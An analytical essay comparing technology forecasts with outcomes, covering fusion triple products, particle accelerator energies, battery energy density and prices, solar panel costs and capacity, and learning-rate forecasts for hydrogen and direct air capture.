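The tokamak record for the triple product did not grow between 1997 and 2025. Doubling every 1.8 years would have raised it about 48,000-fold. JET's best published value from its 2021 campaign was 2.2 × 10²⁰, less than a third of TFTR's, and its 2023 value was lower still.

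The comparison is a little unfair, because a plasma 48,000 times better than TFTR's would be several thousand times better than a power plant requires. A fairer test is the remaining factor of six, which would have taken less than five years to gain at the old pace. No tokamak has closed that gap in more than thirty years.

In 2021 and 2023, JET's researchers ran long pulses to rehearse for ITER. They were not trying to break records, but they set new ones for the total energy from one experiment, first 59 and then 69 megajoules. According to a sceptical essay in Inference (2022), JET's team had planned upgrades after 1997 to reach a gain of 1, then replaced the carbon wall with beryllium and tungsten, as in ITER's design at the time. Atoms from the new wall contaminated the plasma, and the team spent years recovering the old performance with deuterium fuel.

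Laser fusion at the National Ignition Facility in California improved faster than Moore's law, with the energy released per shot doubling about every 1.3 years from 2010 to 2025. The facility uses 192 laser beams to crush a tiny capsule of fuel, which burns in less than a billionth of a second. A shot in 2010 released about 2.5 kilojoules. In December 2022, a shot released 1.5 times as much fusion energy as the lasers delivered, the first gain above 1 in any controlled experiment. In April 2025, a shot released 8.6 megajoules, a gain of 4.13.

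Much of this came from crossing a threshold in August 2021, when the fuel began to heat itself, which raised the yield to eight times the previous record. The gain is also relative only to the energy in the laser light. NIF draws roughly 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, and even the best shot returned about 3% of that.

The triple product does not capture these advances. NIF reached about 1.7 × 10²² in 2017, about 20 times TFTR's record, although laser fusion also has a higher threshold. Its best shots since then have had lower triple products, because fuel that burns well flies apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu therefore end NIF's line on their chart in 2021 and plot its gain separately. Even if the 2017 result is treated as continuing the tokamak line, the triple product's doubling time since 1995 is about five years.

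Magnetic fusion's records in 2025 were for sustaining a plasma longer. In February the French tokamak WEST kept one going for 1,337 seconds at 50 million degrees (Buntz, 2025, *French fusion reactor's 22-minute plasma record boosts energy hopes*). All About Industries reported a world-record triple product at Wendelstein 7-X, a German stellarator, which holds its plasma with twisted magnets. That record is for plasmas lasting tens of seconds, and the value is below the peaks of the 1990s. An article in *Inference* dismisses long pulses without fusion fuel as "little more than a heat-removal and plumbing exercise", but a power plant has to run for months, so that work is still necessary.

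### Why the tokamak curve paused

The most reliable way to improve a tokamak has been to build a bigger one. Researchers estimate confinement time from a formula fitted to results from many machines. Lister gives the version behind ITER's design, which includes these terms:

τ ∝ R^1.39 × a^0.58 × I^0.93 × P^−0.69

Here R is the radius of the doughnut, a the radius of its tube, I the current in the plasma and P the heating power. If the operators double the heating power and change nothing else, the confinement time τ falls by 38%. The energy in the plasma, which is P times τ, rises by only 24%. More heating can bring a plasma to the right temperature, but at constant density this doubling lowers the triple product by about 23%. Doubling both radii nearly quadruples the confinement time, but it also makes the plasma's volume eight times larger.

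ITER's plasma will have a volume of about 830 cubic metres, roughly ten times JET's. Lister and Weisen expected ITER to cost about €500 million a year for ten years. By 2022 the estimated cost was above €20 billion.

Each new machine also took longer to build than the last. Governments began designing ITER together in 1988 and finished a design in 1998, but they balked at the cost and produced a smaller version at half the price in 2001. The current schedule, announced in 2024, calls for ITER to run on deuterium and tritium in 2039, more than fifty years after the design work began.

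The American programme had expected much faster progress. According to a history published by the American Nuclear Society, federal planners in the 1970s thought a demonstration plant could supply electricity by 2000 if the government built a series of test machines on time. Congress wrote the plan into law in 1980, but the government never carried it out. Robert Goldston, then head of the Princeton laboratory, told The Economist that a 1980 forecast had assumed fusion's budget would triple, but that it had fallen to a third. Extrapolating progress over time involves an unstated assumption about spending, and by Goldston's account the 1980 forecast assumed nine times the budget that fusion received.

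Fusion researchers reply that progress will resume when someone builds the next machine. David Campbell of ITER said in the ITER interview that the plot had "sort of saturated" with existing technology, and that ITER was under construction for that reason. Lister and Weisen considered the extrapolation sound because the step in size from JET to ITER is no bigger than the one from medium-sized tokamaks to JET.

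They may well be right about the physics. But if ITER reaches its projected 7.4 × 10²¹ in 2039, the tokamak record will have doubled about every 14 years since 1995. SPARC, a smaller private American tokamak, relies on much stronger magnets instead of size, and its builders plan to run it in 2027. If it reaches its projected peak of about 6 × 10²¹ on schedule, the record will have doubled about every 11 years since 1995. Performance improves with each generation of machine, so it grew exponentially only while new generations arrived every few years.

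In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) similarly recalls that electric rocket engines, like fusion, were once said to be always 30 years away. But engineers could build and test new versions quickly, and hundreds of spacecraft now use them. He worries that useful fusion experiments are too big and expensive for this. NIF's progress supports his view that fast iteration matters, because its team could fire hundreds of shots, each with less than a quarter of a milligram of tritium, and adjust the design between them. JET needed at least 100 milligrams per shot, and its 1997 and 2021 campaigns with the full fuel mixture were 24 years apart.

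### The accelerator curve and the limit that came later

Particle accelerators, the third line on the chart, are a good comparison because they also became very large and expensive. Physicists use them to smash subatomic particles together, and higher energies reveal heavier particles. According to *Big and Small* (2010), each type of accelerator improved exponentially until it reached a ceiling and another type took over. The envelope of their individual curves, known as the Livingston curve, rose by a factor of 10¹⁰ in the 60 years after 1930.

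In 1974 the defence analyst Hawxhurst used this curve as an example of a forecast that had failed because of cost. He read a chart by Robert Ayres, the physicist who published the airliner forecast, as predicting accelerator energies of about 1,000,000 MeV, or 1 TeV, between 1970 and 1975. He wrote that accelerators had not reached this energy because they already cost a significant fraction of a gross national product. In fact, the largest American accelerator, at what is now Fermilab near Chicago, cost about $250 million, or 0.02% of American GNP.

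He had also overlooked a new kind of machine. Older accelerators fired a beam at a stationary target, and most of the energy went into pushing the debris forward. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and nearly all the energy is available for the collision. To compare the two, physicists calculate how energetic a single beam would have to be to produce the same collision with a stationary proton:

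equivalent energy ≈ 2E² / mc²

E is the energy of each beam and mc² is the energy in a proton's mass, 0.94 GeV (1 GeV is 1,000 MeV). CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, opened the first proton collider in 1971. In the following years its beams ran at 26 to 31 GeV each, equivalent to a single beam of about 1.4 to 2 TeV. Measured by this equivalent energy, the forecast had already come true when Hawxhurst wrote that it had failed, although it had failed when measured by actual beam energy, because Fermilab had reached only 0.4 TeV.

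The equivalent energy depends on the square of the beam energy, so it grows twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. This probably explains why Shiltsev finds a doubling every 3.6 years from 1930 to 1990, a factor of about 10⁵, while the Livingston curve rose by 10¹⁰. Anyone who compares accelerators with chips has to choose between these rates.

Enrico Fermi had presented the accelerator curve in 1954, before anyone had built a collider. In the figures physicists usually quote, he extended it to 1994 and got a beam of 5,000 TeV, which would need a ring around the Earth and cost $170 billion. He meant this partly as a joke. But by the late 1980s, Fermilab's Tevatron collider had reached an equivalent energy of about 1,700 TeV in a ring only 6.3 kilometres round. Fermi's energy was about three times too high, and his ring was thousands of times too large because he assumed the older type of machine,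 not a collider.

Cost did eventually limit the growth of accelerator energy, about twenty years after Hawxhurst said it had. In 1993 Congress cancelled the partly built Superconducting Super Collider in Texas after its estimated cost rose above $10 billion. From the Tevatron in 1987 to CERN's Large Hadron Collider in 2022, equivalent energy grew about 57-fold, doubling every six years instead of every two.

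Shiltsev suggests that accelerators, fusion and chips all once grew exponentially because engineers set each goal as a percentage or multiple of what they had already achieved, and regular steps like these compound. Between 2001 and 2011, for example, about 30 upgrades averaging 14% each made the Tevatron's collision rate 50 times higher. The rate doubled every 1.4 years until 2007 and every six years after that, as the team ran out of improvements. On this account, even if two fields grow at the same rate for decades, the growth of one can't be used to predict when the other will slow down.

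### The three tests

The fusion row tests the suggestion that the triple product would continue to double every 1.8 years, together with the 2015 date for ITER.

| Forecast | Did the quantity grow at the forecast rate? | Did the level arrive on time? | Did the consequence follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion keeps pace with Moore's law | No: the tokamak record did not rise between 1995 and 2025 | No: ITER is still under construction | No: no fusion power plant exists |
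| Ayres's curve, as Hawxhurst read it: 1 TeV by 1970–75 | Yes, counting colliders | Yes, counting colliders; about a decade late by beam energy | None stated |
| Fermi: 5,000 TeV in 1994 | Yes: about 37% a year, against 41% forecast | No: 2010, against a margin of ten years | None stated |

Fermi's forecast passes the first test but fails the second, because a small error in the growth rate compounded over 40 years. By the time the Tevatron came within a factor of three of the energy he forecast, accelerator energy was growing much more slowly, and the gap didn't close until the Large Hadron Collider opened.

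## Did batteries and solar panels get a Moore's law?

Batteries and solar panels became exponentially cheaper for decades, though more slowly than computing, but their physical performance never followed a Moore's law. Factories make them in huge numbers, so manufacturers could improve them a little every year, whereas fusion researchers had to wait decades for the next machine.

### Batteries with ten times the energy

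Forecasters who compared batteries with chips usually meant energy density, the energy a battery holds for its weight, measured in watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg). In a 2012 essay for the American Physical Society (APS), the physicist Fred Schlachter recalled a symposium IBM held in California in 2009 on what might replace lithium-ion batteries. The working message there was that there were "no fundamental scientific obstacles" to batteries with ten times the energy of the best ones then available, for the same weight. By the 2012 meeting in the same series, he wrote, the optimism had all but vanished.

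IBM's message had no date, but the US Department of Energy set a deadline of 2017. *Is There a Moore's Law for Batteries?* (Kaschmitter, 2013), a talk by the head of a battery company, gives the department's goal as five times the energy at one-fifth of the cost by that year. Fivefold growth in five years means doubling every 2.2 years, close to the pace of Moore's law.

Sources give different figures for the target. Kaschmitter puts it at about 1,000 Wh/kg and $50 per kilowatt-hour (kWh). *Energy storage emerging* (Trahey, Brushett and colleagues, 2020), which describes the work of the research centre that the department launched in 2012, gives 400 Wh/kg and $100 per kWh. Its figures are for a complete battery pack, including casing, wiring and cooling as well as the cells, which probably explains most of the difference in energy per kilogram.

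Schlachter explained in 2013 why batteries could not improve like chips, in an article that Scientific American's *Moore's Law and battery technology* quotes at length. Electrons take up no meaningful space on a chip, so the limit is how finely manufacturers can print the circuits, and they have repeatedly found ways to print them more finely. A battery stores energy by moving large ions, which take up space, as do the two electrodes that hold them and the electrolyte between. The chemical reaction fixes the voltage. Schlachter concluded that only a change of chemistry could improve capacity significantly.

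A rough calculation shows how low the ceiling is:

energy per kilogram = charge stored per kilogram × voltage

The first lithium-ion cells had one electrode of lithium cobalt oxide and one of graphite, which can hold at most about 274 and 372 ampere-hours per kilogram. Since a cell needs both, the pair holds about 158 ampere-hours per kilogram, or roughly 580 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg) at 3.7 volts. No real cell can reach this limit, because removing all the lithium damages the oxide, and because the electrolyte, metal foils and casing add weight. Kaschmitter puts the first cells at about 100 Wh/kg. Even the theoretical limit was therefore only two and a half doublings higher, which would have taken five years at the pace of chips.

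New electrode materials raise the limit on energy density, and some other chemistries have a much higher limit. The 2009 symposium was about lithium-air batteries, which react lithium with oxygen. Schlachter said they would need a supply of cooled, compressed air without water vapour or carbon dioxide, so a practical battery would be larger and heavier than a lithium-ion one. A General Motors manager told the 2012 meeting that the company was not investing in lithium-air. IBM's own researchers had written in 2010 that lithium-ion batteries took nearly 35 years of research to reach cars, and that lithium-air might take about as long.

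Battery progress looks little like Moore's law even when measured by the best chemistry available at each time. By Kaschmitter's figures, the best rechargeable batteries went from about 50 Wh/kg for lead-acid, which dates from 1859, to 240 Wh/kg for lithium-ion in 2011, a little over two doublings in 152 years. He concluded that energy density rises in unpredictable spurts, when a new chemistry arrives and then matures.

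### Energy density grew about 5% a year

Trahey and colleagues report that lithium-ion cells tripled their energy density between 1991 and 2012, which is 5.4% a year, or a doubling every 13 years. Doubling every two years would have multiplied it about 1,400-fold over the same period. Kaschmitter's figures give energy density growth of 4.7% a year between 1992 and 2011.

Battery University's *Battery Breakthroughs* gives a higher rate, 8% a year for two decades followed by a slowdown. The figure probably measures charge per cell, which rose faster than energy per kilogram because the cells also became heavier. Even this growth may not have been exponential. Kaschmitter found that the standard cylindrical cell used in laptops gained about 100 milliampere-hours a year. A constant gain becomes a smaller percentage as capacity grows, falling from 10% at 1,000 milliampere-hours to about 3% at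 3,000.

By 2014 even optimists about batteries expected much less than the 41% annual improvement that Moore's law would have required. Physics Today's *Can battery technology advance rapidly to “transform the prosperity of the world”?* (2014) compared the views of Steven Chu, a former US energy secretary, and Christopher Mims, a technology columnist. Chu estimated routine progress at 5–10% a year, though he thought a couple of the new approaches might double or triple energy density. Mims estimated a few percent a year and said there was no Moore's law for batteries.

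The research centre missed its fivefold goal for 2017 by a wide margin. Its target was 400 Wh/kg, but most electric-car packs on sale in the mid-2020s held between 150 and 250 Wh/kg.

### Battery prices fell much faster

Battery prices improved about three times as fast as energy density. According to Kaschmitter, the price of a standard lithium-ion cell fell 94%, from about $2.80 per watt-hour to $0.18 by 2013. In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2020) rebuilt the price history from scattered records and argued that price alone understates the improvement because the cells also became smaller and lighter.

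The best-known price series for complete battery packs comes from the research firm BloombergNEF. McKerracher's *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* gives $1,474 per kWh in 2010 and $108 in 2025. The price halved about every four years, so a dollar bought 19% more battery capacity each year, compared with 41% more under Moore's law.

Lithium-ion battery pack prices rose 5% in 2026 to an average of $117 per kilowatt-hour, only the second annual increase since BloombergNEF's survey began in 2010, according to Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. In December 2025, BloombergNEF had expected prices to fall again in 2026 (*Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour*, 2025). Tariffs pushed North American prices up 16%. Prices of packs for grid storage rose 23% because Chinese demand exceeded supply, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack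 Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). Pack prices are still 92% below their 2010 level after adjusting for inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026), and BloombergNEF expects them to resume falling in 2027.

Some of the earlier fall in prices came from thinner profits rather than better technology. BloombergNEF attributed the 2025 drop partly to "cut-throat competition" among Chinese manufacturers with excess factory capacity. A forecaster who treats prices as a measure of technology will overestimate progress during a glut and underestimate it during a shortage.

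Many manufacturers have also given up energy density to save money by switching to lithium iron phosphate batteries, which store less energy per kilogram than nickel-based ones. In 2025, lithium iron phosphate packs averaged $81 per kWh, against $128 for nickel-based packs. Airlines made a similar choice when they bought slower aircraft with cheaper seats.

Schlachter was right about the chemistry but too pessimistic about cars. He calculated that a battery would need a fifth of petrol's energy density to match a petrol car's range, while a 2012 pack had about a hundredth. He therefore expected limited energy density and high cost to keep all-electric cars from replacing the main American family car in the foreseeable future. But drivers didn't need the range of a petrol car, and cheaper cells let carmakers fit bigger packs. The 2010 Nissan Leaf had a range of about 70 miles, according to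 Trahey and colleagues, and many electric cars now go more than 250. About a quarter of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 were electric or plug-in hybrids. But in the United States fewer than one in ten ran on batteries alone, so his forecast about the American family car still holds.

Some analysts have also used solar panels to make a lead-lag forecast for batteries. Trahey and colleagues report the common remark that batteries are ten years behind solar, a comparison they found insightful but incomplete. Nearly all solar panels use one basic design, but cars, aircraft, ships and power grids need different kinds of battery, so battery production may not concentrate on a single product as solar production has.

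### A solar panel can't keep doubling its efficiency

A solar cell's efficiency, the share of sunlight it turns into electricity, has a physical limit, which William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated in 1961. Light arrives in packets called photons, and a photon can free an electron in the cell only if it carries enough energy. The minimum energy needed, called the band gap, depends on the material.

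Photons with less energy than the band gap pass through a solar cell without producing power. Photons with more energy free an electron, but the excess turns into heat. A material with a smaller band gap absorbs more photons but gets less energy from each one, so no single material avoids both losses. The cell must also lose some energy by emitting light. In ordinary sunlight, a cell made of a single material can be at most about 33% efficient, and a silicon cell about 29%.

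Silicon panels on sale today convert about 23% of sunlight into electricity, so silicon's efficiency can't double even once more. Engineers can stack several materials, each tuned to a different part of the spectrum, and laboratories have passed 40% this way under concentrated sunlight. In ordinary sunlight, even infinitely many layers would reach only about 68%, about one and a half doublings from today's panels. According to *Why Moore's Law Doesn't Apply to Clean Technologies*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the power output of a silicon panel of a given size roughly doubled over about half a century, while the computing power of a chip of a given size grew more than a billionfold.

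The price of a watt depends on efficiency and on something else:

price per watt = price per square metre ÷ watts per square metre

Our World in Data's figures show that the price of solar panels per watt fell about 280-fold between 1976 and 2019. If efficiency doubled, it accounts for a factor of two, and the other factor of 140 came from making each square metre more cheaply. Manufacturers sliced the silicon thinner, wasted less of it and built larger factories. They can keep doing this long after efficiency stops rising, but the price per square metre also has a floor, because glass, silicon and metal cost something.

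### Two ways to use the comparison with chips

In July 2008 the former US vice-president Al Gore said that the cost of computer chips had halved every year and a half for 40 years, and that solar cells were beginning to show "the same kind of sharp cost reductions", according to Climateer Invest (2008). Gore wanted the United States to produce all its electricity from clean sources within ten years.

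Solar panel prices fell about eightfold between 2009 and 2019, from just under $3 per watt to 38 cents. If they had halved every 18 months, they would have fallen about 100-fold in a decade. In 2018, fossil fuels still generated more than 60% of American electricity.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and author, used the comparison more cautiously in March 2011. In Scientific American's *Smaller, cheaper, faster*, he plotted three decades of solar panel prices and found that they had fallen by an average of 7% a year. He called this a kind of Moore's law because the prices made a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, but he based his forecast on solar's own rate. He predicted that panels would cost just over 50 cents per watt in 20 years, and that by around 2015 the cost of solar power in the sunniest parts of the United States would match the average retail price of electricity.

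Panels reached 50 cents in 2015. In *Is Moore's Law Really a Fair Comparison for Solar?*, Naam (2015) calculated that prices were 15 years ahead of his forecast. A developer had offered solar power in New Mexico at about 6 cents per kWh without the main subsidy, slightly less than the estimated cost of power from new gas plants. Whole installations had fallen in price more slowly than their panels, and Naam thought installation and maintenance had arguably become the more important costs.

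Naam's forecast was too slow partly because he extended the average annual fall in price, which several years of flat prices before 2009 had lowered. Wright's law would have predicted a faster fall, because production grew very quickly after 2008. By 2015 Naam put the long-run gain in watts per dollar at 14% a year, doubling roughly every five years. Chips, by his estimate, had doubled every 18 months.

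Naam defended the analogy by arguing that both industries improved by using less material per unit of output, and that manufacturers in both planned around the trend. These are reasons to expect costs to fall steadily, but they don't determine how fast. Forecasters now apply solar's rate of decline to hydrogen and nuclear reactors, whose costs may likewise fall at a different rate.

### Kurzweil's doublings

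In February 2008, two months before his newspaper column, Kurzweil forecast that solar would supply all the world's energy within 20 years. He had worked on the forecast with Google co-founder Larry Page for a panel of American engineers. According to Live Science's *Solar Power to Rule in 20 Years, Futurists Say*, he expected the two-year doubling to continue because he considered solar an information technology. He relied on computing only for his confidence that the doubling would continue, not for its rate.

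In a post the following month, Econlib (2008) doubted that solar would keep doubling steadily for two decades. It argued that the doubling would stop if nobody found a way to build solar cheaply on a large scale and should speed up if somebody did, so a steady pace for that long would be "very lucky".

Solar capacity came close to keeping up its earlier rate of doubling. The world had about 16 gigawatts (GW) in 2008, according to PV Tech's *Could Kurzweil be right about solar, the Google of energy?*. IEA-PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026), from an international research programme on solar power, counts 2,276 GW at the end of 2024 and another 698 GW added in 2025. Capacity grew about 186-fold in 17 years, doubling every 2.3 years. Other counts for 2025 differ by only a few percent. For example, *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026), from the European Commission's research centre, gives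 just over 2,950 GW.

Yet solar is far from meeting all the world's energy needs. The energy think tank Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) puts solar generation in 2025 at 2,778 terawatt-hours (TWh). Global electricity demand was 31,779 TWh, according to Argus Media, so solar's share was 8.7%. IEA-PVPS gives a higher share, 10.5%, based on what the installed panels could theoretically produce.

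Electricity is only part of energy use. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, report that the world's total energy supply passed 600 exajoules (EJ) for the first time in 2025, with fossil fuels providing 86%. Solar's 2,778 TWh is 10 EJ, about 1.7% of that supply.

Kurzweil's growth forecast was nearly right, but his starting point was about ten times too high. For 1,000-fold growth to meet all the world's energy needs, solar had to be supplying about 0.1% of them in 2008. The 16 gigawatts of panels installed then generated roughly 16 TWh a year, which was closer to 0.01%. Even if capacity had doubled every two years as he forecast, solar in 2028 would have supplied about half of the electricity the world uses today and about a tenth of the total energy it uses.

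He made the same mistake in later versions. Around 2011 he said solar provided half a percent of the world's energy, so it was eight doublings, or 16 years, from 100%. In the interview Gizmodo quotes, he added a couple of doublings for growth in demand, which made it 20 years. Solar Power World (2016) reported him as saying that the share had reached 2%, "right on schedule", with six doublings left. But Ember puts solar generation in 2015 at 256 TWh, which is less than 0.2% of the world's energy. Solar still hadn't reached 2% in 2025, when it was about six doublings short of 100%, the number Kurzweil had counted in 2016.

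This accounting is somewhat unfair to solar. Evans and Nam explain that the total counts all the heat in fossil fuels, about two-thirds of which is wasted, but only the electricity that solar produces. If solar had to replace only the useful third, about 200 EJ, it would need a little over four more doublings. At the recent pace Ember reports, one doubling every three years, that would take until about 2038.

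Growth may also slow before then. The industry association SolarPower Europe expects the world to install 612 GW in 2026, about 8% less than in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead*. Capacity would then grow by about 21%, a rate that would double it every 3.7 years. IEA-PVPS warns that as solar approaches 15% of a country's electricity, operators have to switch off panels at sunny times, and power prices sometimes go negative. Batteries help with this, and Ember estimates that the world installed enough of them in 2025 to move 14% of that year's new solar generation from midday to other hours.

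### Official outlooks made the opposite error

The International Energy Agency underestimated solar by more than Kurzweil overestimated its growth. The central scenario in its 2012 *World Energy Outlook* had solar capacity rising from 67 GW in 2011 to just over 600 GW in 2035, an average of about 22 GW a year. The world had installed roughly 30 GW in 2011 alone, so the agency expected annual installations, which had been growing exponentially, to stop growing at once.

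The agency had expected the world to have 600 GW of solar capacity in 2035. The world passed that level in about 2019, and in 2025 it installed more than that in a single year.

Starting from 67 GW, a straight line through the agency's figures gives about 380 GW at the end of 2025, while doubling every two years gives about 8,600 GW. The actual figure was about 2,970 GW, roughly eight times the straight-line projection and a third of the doubling projection.

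The agency has always said that its scenarios are not forecasts. The central one showed what would follow from the policies that governments had adopted or announced, and governments later adopted stronger policies. But the figures in the agency's more ambitious 2010 solar roadmap were also too low. It set out a path to about 3,000 GW by 2050, a level the world reached around the start of 2026.

Falling prices were a large part of the reason. According to *Snapshot of photovoltaics*, spending on solar fell by 11.5% in 2025 while new installations rose by more than 15%, so each gigawatt cost about a quarter less than the year before. Some of that drop was unsustainable. IEA-PVPS reports that panel prices in China have fallen by more than 60% since 2023 and that manufacturers have accumulated losses of close to $5 billion.

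### The three tests

| Forecast | Did the quantity grow at the forecast rate? | Did the level arrive on time? | Did the consequence follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US energy department: five times the battery energy density by 2017 | No: about 5% a year, against 38% | No: packs remain well short of 400 Wh/kg | Partly: electric cars spread, but because of cheaper packs |
| US energy department: battery packs at $100 per kWh by 2017 | No: prices fell about 15% a year, against 28% | No: electric-car packs got there in 2024 | Yes, late: electric cars and grid storage became common |
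| Gore: solar costs fall as fast as chip costs | No: about eightfold in ten years, against 100-fold | No date for a price | No: US electricity was mostly fossil-fuelled in 2018 |
| Kurzweil: solar doubles every two years and meets all energy needs by 2028 | Yes: capacity grew 36% a year, against 41% | No: 1.7% of total energy in 2025 | No: fossil fuels still provide 86% |
| Naam: panels at about 50 cents per watt by 2031 | No: prices fell much faster | Yes: about 15 years early | Yes: solar was competitive in the sunniest states by about 2015 |
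| International Energy Agency: about 600 GW of solar by 2035 | No: capacity grew much faster | Yes: about 16 years early | None stated |

Kurzweil's forecast passes the first test, but the result depends on the starting year. It would fail from 2015 to 2025, when solar generation grew 27% a year, compared with the 41% he forecast.

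## Can solar power's learning rate be borrowed for hydrogen, carbon capture and reactors?

Solar's learning rate has so far been a poor guide to the cost of hydrogen and of capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and nuclear reactors have a far worse cost record than solar panels. Forecasters borrow the rate partly because people in clean energy hope to repeat solar's success.

### How a learning rate becomes a cost forecast

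The forecaster needs a starting cost, a learning rate and a deployment path, meaning how much of the technology people will build and when. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), a study of future fusion costs, combines them like this:

Cₙ = C₁ × (1 − x)ᵈ, with n = 2ᵈ

C₁ is the cost of the first plant, Cₙ the cost of the nth, x the learning rate and d the number of times total production has doubled. This is Wright's law in another notation. The number of doublings that halve the cost is:

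d = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − x)

| Learning rate | Doublings to halve the cost | Growth in total production that takes | Cost left after 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 | 9-fold | 11% |
| 12% | 5.4 | 43-fold | 28% |
| 8% | 8.3 | 320-fold | 43% |
| 2% | 34.3 | 21 billion-fold | 82% |

If fusion's cost falls only 2% each time capacity doubles, it will never halve in practice. Live in the Future's *Fusion Power Needs 34 Capacity Doublings to Halve Its Cost* starts with a hypothetical first commercial plant of 500 megawatts. Ten doublings would bring fusion to 512 gigawatts, about 6% of the world's electricity capacity, and 34 would bring it to more than a million times the world's capacity.

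The starting cost matters too. Suppose the target is $100 and the learning rate is 20%. A technology that starts at $1,000 needs just over 10 doublings of cumulative production, or about 1,300 times as much. One that starts at $2,000 needs about 11,000 times as much. If the learning rate is only 10%, the technology that starts at $1,000 needs nearly four million times as much.

### Hydrogen forecasts went the wrong way

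Electrolysers that run on renewable power make "green" hydrogen, which competes with cheaper "grey" hydrogen from natural gas. According to Roberts's podcast interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, researchers at Oxford argued in 2021 that electrolysers were on a learning curve like those of solar panels and batteries, and would become extremely cheap if the world built enough of them. Global Tipping Points reproduces a 2021 chart by the Energy Transitions Commission, an industry-backed group, that shows hydrogen's cost falling as electrolyser capacity grows. Its capacity axis runs from 0.1 to 10,000 gigawatts, or almost 17 doublings. Atouife (2024) compared electrolysis with solar and wind power in their early days, when both were expensive and served only niche uses.

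BloombergNEF forecast that green hydrogen would cost 75% less by 2030 as electrolysers got cheaper, according to the Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership. Wood Mackenzie's *Can green hydrogen compete on cost?* forecast that the two main types of electrolyser would become 35–50% cheaper by 2025. Neither summary gives a learning rate, so it is unclear how much either firm based its forecast on solar's.

BloombergNEF's 2024 survey found that the cost of producing and installing electrolysers had risen by more than 50% in a year in China, the United States and Europe. *Updated Hydrogen Costings*, a summary of the survey, puts the cost at about $600 per kilowatt for a Chinese electrolyser and $2,500 for a Western one, and attributes most of the rise in the West to inflation.

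In December 2024, BloombergNEF more than tripled its estimate of green hydrogen's cost in 2050, citing electrolyser costs, according to Bloomberg's *Green hydrogen prices will remain stubbornly high for decades* (2024). pv magazine's *The Hydrogen Stream* (2024) gives the new estimates as $3.74–11.70 per kilogram in 2024 and $1.60–5.09 in 2050. That is a fall of about 57% in 26 years, whereas the firm had previously expected a 75% fall by 2030. A year and a half earlier, it had said that new green plants in five major economies could undercut existing grey ones by up to 18% in 2030. Hydrogen Central puts grey hydrogen at $1.11–2.35 per kilogram, with little change expected by 2050.

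Even a correct learning rate for electrolysers would have let forecasters predict only part of the cost of hydrogen, because electrolysers run on purchased electricity, while the sunlight for solar panels is free. A perfect electrolyser needs about 39 kilowatt-hours to make a kilogram of hydrogen, and real ones use 50 or more. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone costs at least $2.50 per kilogram, which is more than grey hydrogen costs.

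Hydrogen deployment also fell short of forecasts. Bloomberg described cancelled projects and sluggish demand, and DNV's *Energy Transition Outlook* cut its forecast of European hydrogen demand to 2050 by 45% from its 2022 projection, partly because green hydrogen cost more than expected. A forecast that relies on rapid deployment to reach a low cost assumes that people will buy the technology while it is still expensive. With solar, governments in Germany, Spain and elsewhere paid for that stage through large subsidies.

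### Air capture and the $100 tonne

Direct air capture machines bind carbon dioxide from the air with a chemical, then release the gas so that operators can bury it. The usual cost target, which the US government adopted, is $100 per tonne.

*Buying down the Cost of Direct Air Capture* (2021) calculated that several hundred million dollars of investment could bring air capture down to a target cost if it learned as quickly as comparable successful technologies. The paper argued that spending the money would show whether costs would fall, as they did for solar panels, or fail to fall, as with nuclear power. This is a sensible use of a borrowed rate because it sets the budget for an experiment that would be informative even if the rate were wrong.

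Others used solar's learning rate as a prediction. Tobias Schmidt, who studies energy technology at ETH Zurich, told Roberts that most papers on the future cost of air capture simply assumed solar's 20–25%. He objected that nobody will ever mass-produce air-capture plants as small, identical units like solar panels.

Many forecasts also started from a cost that was too low. In *The cost of direct air capture and storage can be reduced*, Young, McQueen and colleagues (2023) point out that cost estimates usually rise between the laboratory and the first commercial plant, as engineers find problems and meet safety rules, and fall only after that. Earlier studies had applied learning rates to estimates from before the rise, some of which were ten times too low. Young and colleagues estimate that a first plant using solid filters would cost $1,300–3,100 per tonne.

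The Swiss company Climeworks, which then ran the world's only commercial air capture plants, had quoted $500–600 per tonne in 2019 and €1,000 in 2021. To get close to those figures, Young and colleagues had to assume free waste heat, no financing costs and no charge for compressing or storing the gas. They expect the cost of air capture to level off at $100–600 per tonne between 2050 and 2075, depending on how fast the world builds it. Reaching the bottom of that range requires learning rates of about 15–19%, cheap energy and capital, and machines that use half as much energy.

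Some parts of a plant will hardly get cheaper. Katrin Sievert, Schmidt and Bjarne Steffen estimated the cost of air capture part by part, and Renewable Carbon's *Cost of direct air carbon capture to remain higher than hoped* notes that the plants include mature equipment such as compressors. If capturing a tonne cost $1,000 and such equipment accounted for a fixed $200 of that, the total could never reach $100, however fast everything else improved.

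The plants have struggled to run. Climeworks opened Mammoth, in Iceland, in May 2024 with 12 of 72 planned collector units, then stopped expanding it because the units captured less than expected in the harsh weather. Mammoth removed a net 675 tonnes of CO2 in the first half of 2026, up from 119 a year earlier (Jendrischik, 2026, *Climeworks Mammoth*). The 2026 figure is about 6% of the rate Climeworks plans for the full plant. But two rebuilt units have met their design target for six months, and Climeworks says its operating cost per tonne has more than halved. Occidental Petroleum's much larger plant in Texas was supposed to start in late 2024 and is now expected to open at the end of 2026 (Hiar, 2026, *World's largest carbon removal plant to open at the end of 2026*).

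Prices show little sign of a solar-like curve either. Meissner, Burke and Taschini (2026), in *Carbon dioxide removal prices and the challenge of emissions trading system integration*, compiled contracts for 43 million tonnes of long-lasting removal by all methods. From these, Meissner and Burke report learning rates of 1% overall and near zero or negative for air capture, for which the literature had suggested 5–20%.

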